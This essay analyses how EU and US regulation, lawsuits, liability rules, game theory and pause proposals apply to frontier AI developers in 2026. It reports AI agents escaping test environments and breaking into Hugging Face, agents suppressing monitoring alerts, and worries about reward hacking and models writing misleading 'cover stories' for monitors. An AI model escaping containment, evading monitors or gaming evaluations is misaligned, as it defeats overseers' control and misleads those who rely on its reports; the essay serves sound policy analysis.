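The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August and adds that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes two sets, one on safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring, and another, sent to more than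 30 companies, on copyright and training data.

Asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases", according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, disclosed that it had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a report by Euronews, links these requests to the Hugging Face break-in and Claude's three break-ins. The Commission had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient. By early December it had publicly used only its power to request information, and a request is not a finding that a company broke the law.

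The summer's incidents also exposed a dispute about when the Act applies. The break-ins happened during tests, and some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepted that the rules do not apply during testing but said they do once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Virkkunen, by contrast, has said the rules cover a model's whole life cycle.

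If the official is right, a developer can test a dangerous model behind weak barriers without breaking the Act until the model gets through them. Internal deployment may also fall outside the Act. Its preamble indicates that a model is not on the market if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and that do not affect people's rights. Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 might fit that description, although a company that uses such a model to build its next product would have a weaker case for saying so.

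### American state laws

A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling mass casualties or similar harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and mainly requires disclosure.

SB 53's main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and regularly submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for a company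 with billions in revenue.

SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable but leaves the company free to choose what to promise. A developer could therefore comply by writing in its framework that it will release models when the evidence is inconclusive, and then doing so. It would break the law if it promised to stop and then carried on.

New York came closer to a ban in June 2025, when its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes with the legislature. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the ban and largely follows California's SB 53. It gives developers less time than SB 53 to report an incident, 72 hours, and sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

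Illinois's law adds audits. An audit helps most if the auditor judges the risk itself, because an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own plan will approve a company that followed a weak plan.

### Proposals in Congress

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI. The main bipartisan House bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the bill would have stopped states from imposing new substantive duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published a summary, but not the full text, of a revised version that would let states keep stronger laws.

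An earlier draft by the same two members would have limited state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI", as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Industry replies that companies working nationwide need one consistent standard. Fiefia's objection is stronger when no convincing safety argument exists, because legislators do not yet know which requirements will work and states can try several at once.

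Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of October 2026 would go further than either version. Independent auditors would have to verify that a developer met federal safety standards before it released a covered model, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Without that verification, the developer could not lawfully release the model, but the requirement would not stop it from using the model internally. Cantwell may chair the Senate Commerce Committee after the Democrats' victory in November, but the law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

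### Lawsuits that ask judges to stop development

Since no American statute clearly forbids releasing a model of unknown safety, some plaintiffs are trying to block such releases under older, general laws. On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California law against unlawful or unfair business practices. The plaintiffs want a judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best systems on the day of filing. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that they also want to stop AI systems from directing research into more capable ones.

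The plaintiffs first have to show that they lost money or property. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). This claim is plausible because California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023.

The plaintiffs will find it harder to show that the companies' conduct is unlawful or unfair. They argue that it violates the state's policy of promoting safe frontier AI, creates a public nuisance and threatens computer systems with unauthorised access. They also cite a California law under which a developer cannot defend itself by saying that its AI caused the harm autonomously (Athrappully, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*, 2026). The companies can answer that SB 53 already sets the state's policy and requires disclosure, and that a judge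 should not impose a stricter rule than the one Newsom vetoed. Unauthorised access is the plaintiffs' best ground, because it is already illegal and has happened. But past break-ins would more easily justify an order to secure tests than a freeze on all stronger models. No court had ruled by 13 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

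State governments have asked for narrower orders, mostly against OpenAI alone. In June the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, mainly over harm to ChatGPT's users. In September the Attorney General requested an order that would let the company build new models only under outside oversight, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight other states sued in October to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values.

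OpenAI could arrange the requested outside oversight within months, and it has already signed agreements with four assessors. The eight states' condition could amount to an indefinite ban, because nobody knows how to ensure that a self-improving model is aligned. The condition would also move the burden of proof to OpenAI, which no current American statute does.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and creating a public nuisance. He wants the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices. According to his complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during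 testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho says the lawsuit could lead a judge to order better monitoring and could produce a fuller account of what happened. That account would come from discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, and would be lost if the parties settled early.

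The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Bot Mutiny cites an Axios report that the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents on 14 October. The FTC can act against a deceptive practice, or an unfair one that is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The agency therefore need not wait for harm, but it would have to prove that harm is likely, which is hard when nobody can measure the risk. Such investigations can take years.

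### Negligence and the developer's own records

Someone harmed by an AI model can sue the developer for negligence. The victim generally has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. A regulator can act before harm happens, but a victim can usually sue for damages only afterward.

American courts sometimes judge reasonable care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose a delay would cost a developer $500 million and cut the chance of a $10 billion accident from 8% to 2%. The delay would prevent $600 million of expected harm, so skipping it would be negligent. If the delay instead cut the chance from 4% to 2%, it would prevent $200 million of expected harm, and a reasonable company could skip it. A developer that does not know whether the chance without the delay is 4% or 8% cannot tell whether skipping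 it would be negligent, and after an accident the victim would have to persuade the court that it was.

The developer's own records can help the victim's case. An internal report that concludes "we cannot rule out" a dangerous ability shows that the company could foresee the harm. Evidence that managers read the report and released the model anyway can support punitive damages, which punish conscious disregard for safety. In a 1981 case over a burning Ford Pinto, a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages, partly because Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable.

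Recorded doubts about safety do not prove carelessness, and a developer that also restricted access and hired outside testers could use the same documents to show that it had been careful. It could also argue that its rivals had the same problem, but that defence is limited. In 1932 an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios that would have warned of it. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

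Negligence law also deters catastrophes poorly because a company can pay only what it has, and no court could award damages after human extinction. For example, if a developer worth $1.3 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $100 billion, but the developer's expected loss is at most $13 billion.

### The EU's new product liability rules

New EU rules on defective products expressly cover software, including AI systems, but apply only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A model released earlier, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, stays under the old rules unless the developer later modifies it substantially.

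The victim has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data that they did not use professionally. As a company, Hugging Face could not have used these rules against OpenAI.

Victims of AI systems will rarely have the evidence to prove a defect, so the rules let a victim who presents a plausible case ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence it has. If the company does not disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

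A further presumption applies when the company has disclosed its evidence but the case is still too technical for the victim to prove. The victim then has to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. It may also avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states can remove that defence.

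The first presumption encourages disclosure because a company can lose by withholding a safety assessment, but a company that never wrote one has nothing to withhold. The victim would then have to rely on the other presumptions, for example by showing that the missing assessment broke the AI Act and that the duty to write it was meant to prevent the damage. The last defence could also favour a developer when no convincing safety argument exists, because the developer could say that no existing test would have revealed that its model was scheming. A published warning about that danger would make the defence harder to sustain.

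### Anthropic's prospectus

Under American securities law, a company that sells shares to the public is liable to buyers if its registration documents contain a materially false statement or mislead by leaving out a fact. The company may sell shares in a dangerous business if it describes the danger.

Anthropic warned investors in an amended filing on 10 November, before its shares began trading on 19 November, that "the scale of harm that could result from a catastrophic AI-related incident" might be more than the entire insurance industry could underwrite. This warning protects Anthropic against investors who later complain that they were not told, but it does not protect people who own no shares.

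A warning can also mislead if it describes something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, which had warned of possible privacy failures without revealing one it had already found. A developer that knows its models have escaped from tests should therefore tell investors that this has happened.

### The incentive to write less

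Each of these laws gives a developer some reason to be careful about what it puts in writing. Two days after Anthropic filed its warning about uninsurable harm, the four nonprofits quoted it in their complaint. Bonta cited one OpenAI report disclosing that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and another finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Both reports are useful to anyone trying to make AI safer, but OpenAI might have avoided giving the state this evidence by not publishing them.

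A cautious lawyer could advise a developer to avoid numerical estimates of risk, to discuss doubts in conversation rather than in writing, or to have lawyers commission sensitive studies so that the company can claim privilege. SB 53 gives developers another reason to be vague, because a company can more easily break its own framework if it publishes a precise threshold instead of a general aim. Anthropic's roadmap goals, which it calls "not hard commitments", would be difficult to enforce, although none of the reasons it gave for rewriting its policy concerned liability.

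So far there is little sign that the leading companies have become less open about their models' failures. OpenAI and Anthropic published a great deal about them in the months after July. But most of the lawsuits are only weeks or months old, and companies may publish less if a court relies on their research papers in awarding large damages.

One remedy is to require the documents and specify their contents, so that a company gains nothing by leaving them out. The EU and California already do part of this. A stronger rule could require a numerical estimate of risk, the statistic used and a list of unresolved doubts. Because a company can satisfy a documentation rule with a long report that contains little useful information, Cantwell's framework would also give auditors the access they need.

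Governments can also protect people who disclose what a company leaves out. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, the EU's AI Office has opened a channel for them, and Fiefia's proposal in Utah would protect employees who report problems. These protections help only if someone inside the company has noticed the problem.

Another approach is to limit how courts can use safety documents. American courts already refuse to treat a repair made after an accident as proof of negligence, since companies might otherwise leave the hazard in place. In aviation, lawyers suing for damages cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident, though they can use its investigators' factual findings. Pilots who promptly report their own accidental violations to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. A similar rule for AI could protect a developer's analysis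 of its mistakes while letting victims use the underlying facts, such as records of what the model did. The rule should not protect a decision to release a model despite a known danger, because liability law is meant to deter such decisions.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed raising damages instead. If an AI system caused a small harm that showed it could have caused a catastrophe too large to insure, courts would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. The developer would then pay for that risk before a catastrophe left it unable to pay. The Hugging Face break-in is the kind of near miss he has in mind. His proposal would make developers more careful, but judges would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that did not happen, and the victim's lawyers would start by asking for the developer's own risk assessment.

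## Which response developers and governments choose under competition

Few laws stop a developer that cannot show its model is acceptably safe, so the company usually decides for itself how to respond. Its decision depends heavily on what it expects its rivals to do. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on other people's decisions, can show when trust between rivals would be enough to produce a pause.

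### A game between two developers

Suppose two developers each have a model without a convincing safety argument. Each must pause or proceed without knowing what the other will do. The invented scores below show how well one developer does, taking into account revenue, influence and the chance of a catastrophe.

| | Its rival pauses | Its rival proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 8 | 1 |
| It proceeds | 6 | 3 |

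Each developer does best by matching its rival. If the rival pauses with probability *p*, pausing has an expected payoff of 8*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 7*p*, and proceeding has an expected payoff of 6*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + 3*p*. Pausing is therefore at least as good as proceeding when *p* is at least one half. A developer that puts *p* at 40% expects 3.8 from pausing and 4.2 from proceeding, so it proceeds, although it would prefer that both pause.

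Two developers that both want a joint pause can fail to get one merely because each doubts that the other will pause. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Good evidence about each other's intentions solves the problem.

If the gain from proceeding alone rises from 6 to 9, proceeding is worth 3 + 6*p*, which is more than the 1 + 7*p* from pausing for every possible *p*. Even a developer that is certain its rival will pause gets 9 by proceeding and 8 by pausing. Both developers therefore proceed and get 3 each, although they would have got 8 each if both had paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trusting the rival to pause does not change a developer's best choice. A penalty of more than 2 points for proceeding makes pausing the best choice whatever the rival does.

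Companies' statements are not enough to tell which game they are in. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). A developer in a stag hunt would say this sincerely, but one in a prisoner's dilemma would also want its rivals to believe it, since it gains most by continuing while they pause. That gain is probably growing, because a company that uses its best model to build the next one can turn a short lead into a longer one.

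Extra rivals make a joint pause harder. If a developer is 80% sure that each of three rivals will pause, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all three pause is about 51%, which is just enough for the developer to pause in the stag hunt. With four rivals the chance falls to 41%, and the developer proceeds.

### Racing with knowledge of rivals

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice*, first circulated in 2013, models a race in which developers choose how careful to be. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI causes no disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins.

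Suppose two teams are racing, each with a skill equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and each regards a victory by the other as no better than a disaster. If neither team knows anyone's skill, including its own, the best choice for both is a safety level of one half, and the race ends in disaster half the time.

The result is worse if both teams know both skill levels, because a team that does not know the race is close has no reason to abandon its precautions to win. A team that leads by 0.3 in skill can stay ahead with a safety level of just under 0.3. At any higher level, its rival could overtake it by abandoning all precautions. The teams' skill levels differ by one third on average, so the average safety level falls to one third and the chance of disaster rises to two thirds.

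Hostility between the teams also affects how safely they act. If each team thinks a safe victory by its rival is half as good as its own, the trailing team has less reason to take risks, and the team with a lead of 0.3 can choose a safety level of almost 0.6.

The teams in this model cannot observe each other's precautions or make agreements, whereas real companies might. The result therefore suggests that publishing capabilities without also checking safeguards could make a close race more dangerous, but it is not evidence against all openness.

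### Greenblatt's prediction and the record of 2026

In 2025 Greenblatt predicted that no company would hold off on building an AI that beats top experts just because it could not make a strong safety case. He expected such a pause to last many years and to end the company's position as a leading developer. He also thought that a company more responsible than its rivals probably should not pause, because it could use its powerful models to reduce the danger from others. Leaders of less responsible companies would tell themselves the same thing. He thought companies would probably continue even at a 5% annual risk of existential catastrophe, though some might stop if their leaders put the risk above 50%.

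So far, OpenAI and Anthropic have stopped parts of their work for between 11 days and at least six weeks. OpenAI says its September pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Neither company halted development to wait for a convincing safety argument. Anthropic's hold on general releases of new frontier models comes closest because it has no end date, but it does not cover training or internal use.

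This is weak confirmation, since the AI Greenblatt had in mind, which outperforms experts, does not exist yet. Companies that stop for six weeks now may or may not stop for years later. One of his supporting observations is also out of date. He wrote that hardly any company showed public interest in coordinating a slowdown, but by the end of 2026 several were asking governments to help them coordinate one.

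Google did not match Anthropic's restraint. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a republished article, counts four Gemini 4 frontier models released between mid-October and 18 November, ending with Gemini 4 Neon. Google opened Gemini 4 Argon to the public on 13 October, so the start of that count is right, but the total needs a better source. All four came out before Anthropic announced its delay on 30 November, so they show that Google carried on, but not that it sped up in response.

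### Employees' fears and shareholders' expectations

On 24 November Mills reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Her sources worried about reward hacking, and about the most advanced models hiding their reasoning or writing a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

Some sources thought the problem was fixable, some wanted the companies to use future frontier models only internally, and others wanted them to stop training new models entirely. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage.

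More than two dozen sources is a lot for a story of this kind, and neither company denied in its published reply that employees were worried. Many of these employees probably own shares that would lose value if releases stopped, which makes their alarm more credible. But Mills did not name them, and outsiders cannot tell what proportion of the staff agrees.

Anthropic had begun trading publicly five days earlier. On the day of the report, its shares fell below their listing price in premarket trading, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Many things move a share price in its first week, so the report may not have caused the fall. But the listing means that shareholders can now respond to a delay by selling their shares on any trading day.

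Anthropic's share offering also affects what it can publish. Its prospectus states that Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". thezvi, who quotes the line, adds that the company is in a legally sensitive quiet period until 14 December, and that publishing new technical figures during this period could lead to lawsuits over why the prospectus left them out. A company in this position may have to choose between publishing information that would reassure its rivals and avoiding lawsuits from its investors.

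### Amodei's proposals for a slower frontier

Employees called for joint action in a letter in July 2026, and their executives asked for progressively stronger measures over the second half of the year. In June, Amodei had compared AI to aviation in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wanted qualified outsiders to test powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also wanted government to have the power to block a release. He added that the most powerful systems might one day be more like nuclear materials than aircraft, and might then need stricter rules.

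By September, Amodei wanted developers to slow down. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI was speeding up its own development and that a swarm of agents like the one that broke into Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He had seen little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment.

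His plan had three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, as bank supervisors have in some banks.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the problem of checking compliance.

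Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined Altman and Musk in supporting him, as Alberto describes.

In November, Amodei turned from voluntary steps to legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing. According to Mathur, regulators could now block training and internal use as well as release. Amodei also wants Congress to let states pass stricter laws and to leave companies liable for the harm they cause.

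The speed limit, the most concrete part, would bar a company from using a much more capable new model in research on its successors for 60 to 90 days. Suppose a successor would take 240 days to build with the old model and 120 with the new one, which doubles researchers' speed. With a 90-day wait, the researchers do 90 days' worth of the work at the old pace and the remaining 150 days' worth in 75 days. They finish after 165 days, 45 days later than they would without the wait. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would delay them by seven days.

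If the new model made researchers ten times as fast, the 90-day wait would set them back 81 days. The rule therefore causes the longest delay when AI is speeding up research most, which is a strong point in its favour. However, a company could avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none large enough to count as a much more capable model.

thezvi supports most of these principles but doubts that they would bind a company that wanted to evade them. He cannot see how to write a risk-report requirement that xAI or Meta, or even Anthropic, would find difficult to game. He attributes the evaluators' limited access to the companies' wish to protect trade secrets. These are good reasons for giving a regulator the power to reject a report instead of merely receiving it.

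### Pachocki's common limits

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed on 22 November that developers agree not to cross certain capability levels until they can understand and monitor their models better. He chose perplexity as the measure because every company could use it.

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so a lower score means better prediction. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.76 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 47%, and a score of 0.70 means about 50%.

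Pachocki thinks this small difference matters a great deal. He reports that OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematical results once their base model reached about 0.76. He expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be. Microsoft then reported 0.819 for its own base model, about the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores are directly comparable because Microsoft used OpenAI's test text and divided it into tokens the same way.

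Mint lists four weaknesses of perplexity as a measure that Pachocki concedes. Companies train and test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. It leaves out improvements made after pretraining, including chain-of-thought reasoning. And nobody knows the lowest possible score, so as models approach it, ever smaller improvements in score may bring ever larger jumps in ability.

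The most serious omission is that perplexity doesn't account for later training. On OpenAI's graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although they are almost three years apart. A limit based on perplexity alone would therefore have missed most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025. OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other evaluations, which helps, but the difficult negotiations would then be about those evaluations.

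Once permission depends on the score, a developer has a reason to score badly, and could do so by leaving text resembling the test out of its training data. The racing model also suggests a risk in publishing the scores, because, as Pachocki acknowledged, they show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. The benefit depends on someone also checking each company's safeguards. I still count the publication as progress, because companies cannot agree on a limit to something that nobody measures.

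### Agreements without enforcement

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman built on Pachocki's idea by proposing limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. They reasoned that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if people could not understand it. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up that control.

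Amodei and OpenAI agree that developers should have to demonstrate safety before crossing a threshold, but they differ over who decides. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI relies on agreement between companies, while Amodei relies on law. OpenAI's proposal does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or specify a penalty. Such an agreement might be enough in the stag hunt if each company could see that the others were keeping to it, but it would fail in the prisoner's dilemma.

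The White House accord of 29 September has the same weakness, because it is voluntary and the companies that signed it agreed to police themselves. Altman describes the accord as a promise to develop standards and best practices, and he wants perplexity to be part of that discussion. The companies' planned standards body would have to settle what OpenAI's proposal leaves open, but its members would be the companies it was meant to restrain.

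### Antitrust law

A joint slowdown might also be illegal under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they usually condemn a deal to limit output without considering its justification. Felstead warns that an agreement to stop developing and releasing products has the form of an output limit.

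He compares versions of a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers pause when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself under public pressure, because there is no agreement, and high if the companies sign a contract with each other. A middle version, in which each company contracts separately with the same auditor, is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still restricts another's products. The features that make a pause credible, such as commitments, verification and penalties, are also the best evidence of an unlawful agreement.

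Safety may not be a defence under US antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, decided in 1978, engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public by lowering the quality of their work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as contrary to the basic policy of the Sherman Act.

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that by 21 September, nine days after Amodei's essay, plaintiffs had accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow development. Executives who publicly endorse each other's essays have not necessarily agreed on anything. But antitrust plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses, so company lawyers have reason to be cautious.

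AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, was skeptical, saying "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging" (quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*). Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, who enforced antitrust law under President Biden, also saw no need for an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

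The officials are right about much of what companies call safety cooperation. Since 2014 the government has advised that competitors can generally share technical information about cyber threats, and sharing a jailbreak or a monitoring method is similar. An agreement about when to train or release a model is different, and the 2014 advice does not settle whether it would be legal. Companies could ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. The department might approve the plan, but its approval would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs.

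Congress could remove the antitrust problem more cleanly by requiring developers to stop at a specified threshold than by granting a broad exemption, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. The requirement would also provide the penalty needed to deter developers from defecting in a prisoner's dilemma. A broad exemption would let companies coordinate without requiring them to, and it would also shield ordinary collusion.

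### The case against a slowdown

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that powerful companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios article, quotes Sacks's argument that large companies can absorb the fixed cost of compliance while makers of small custom models cannot. If audits and reports cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.04% of revenue at a company with revenue of $50 billion, but 20% at one with $100 million.

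The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares the plan to drug companies writing approval rules so expensive to meet that cheap generics never reach the market. A threshold could limit the damage, and Amodei's June proposal applies only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. But computing gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold will gradually cover smaller companies unless someone raises it. The critics are also right that a slowdown favours whoever is ahead when it starts, and Anthropic is one of the leaders.

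Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video startup, is more worried about the officials who would hold the power to block models. The government's 90-minute order to Anthropic in June shows that his fear is reasonable. In his June essay, Amodei proposes confining the power to four named risks and adding protections against political favouritism, but he leaves those protections vague.

Other industry leaders object to the premise. Zuckerberg wants rapid development to continue, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued in 2025 that people make AI safe by developing it in the open, not by leaving it to a few companies. Huang has a commercial interest in this view, because Nvidia sells more chips when more companies train models. Openness helped outsiders find flaws in earlier technologies, but it helps less when a model's weights have been released and nobody can recall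 them.

Trump rejected the slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei's own figures give this argument force. He puts the American lead over China at rarely more than six to 12 months, and he wants an extra year or two. If Chinese developers carry on at full speed, a year of American delay would use up the whole lead. thezvi replies that the lead is larger, and that Chinese companies would be slower to push beyond the frontier than to catch up with it. He may be right, since following is easier than leading, but nobody has tested this.

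Chinese state media were hostile for the opposite reason. The *Global Times* called Amodei's essay an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". This is partly fair, because Amodei proposes cooperating with China while keeping American controls on chip exports to it, so China would be agreeing to slow down while it was behind. A Chinese government that suspected a trap would act like a stag hunt player with a low *p* and proceed with development.

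### Calls to stop altogether

Others think pacing is too weak. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, asked developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no company paused. In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called for an international ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), arguing that nobody knows how to control such a system. The four non-profits that sued the leading companies in November want a court to freeze capabilities at their current level.

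Stopping development until a convincing safety argument exists makes the burden of proof clear. Neither the arrival of a set date nor a rival's release is a reason to restart. This position also avoids having to design safety tests for systems that nobody yet understands.

Amodei calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI before democracies do, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes it can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The argument about authoritarian states applies only to a pause that leaves them out, and thezvi would like Amodei to say whether he would want a pause that included everyone. The argument about benefits is serious because a ban on more capable models could delay cures for diseases, but existing models could still do a great deal of useful research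 during a ban. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether developers can learn to build powerful AI safely while building it, and Amodei does not explain how he would discover that they cannot.

A global ban would be very hard to enforce. Governments would have to monitor large computing facilities in rival countries and agree on what to do about a violation. A 90-day waiting period would also need inspectors, but a mistake in enforcing it would matter less.

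### From voluntary review to a binding stop

By the end of November, 11 weeks after Amodei's September essay, Congress had passed no law in response. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes how the Commerce Department had already forced Fable and Mythos offline in June by barring foreign nationals from using them, citing national security. The government used a power it already had to respond to a specific jailbreak, and did not have to decide how likely a catastrophe was.

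The Hugging Face break-in in July was stronger evidence that a developer had lost control of its models, yet it led to a voluntary accord. Export controls let the US government restrict who may use a model, but it has no comparable power over how a model behaves during testing. The damage was also small, and Amodei observed that the incident was easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt.

Serious harm to people outside the industry would probably change this, especially if investigators could trace it to one model. The FAA, for example, grounded the Boeing 737 MAX only after data linked two crashes. A similar sequence in AI would probably lead governments to stop the model involved. They might not stop other companies' models, because officials could treat the harm as one developer's mistake, as they could with the faulty tests that several companies shared.

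Stopping a developer before harm occurs requires a law that makes the developer show that its model is safe. Regulators could then act when the safety argument is missing or unconvincing. Senator Cantwell's framework would let them do so for releases, and Amodei's proposal would let them do so for both training and releases. Fines as small as California's are unlikely to deter a company that gains from releasing a leading model first, so regulators would need the power to block the model.

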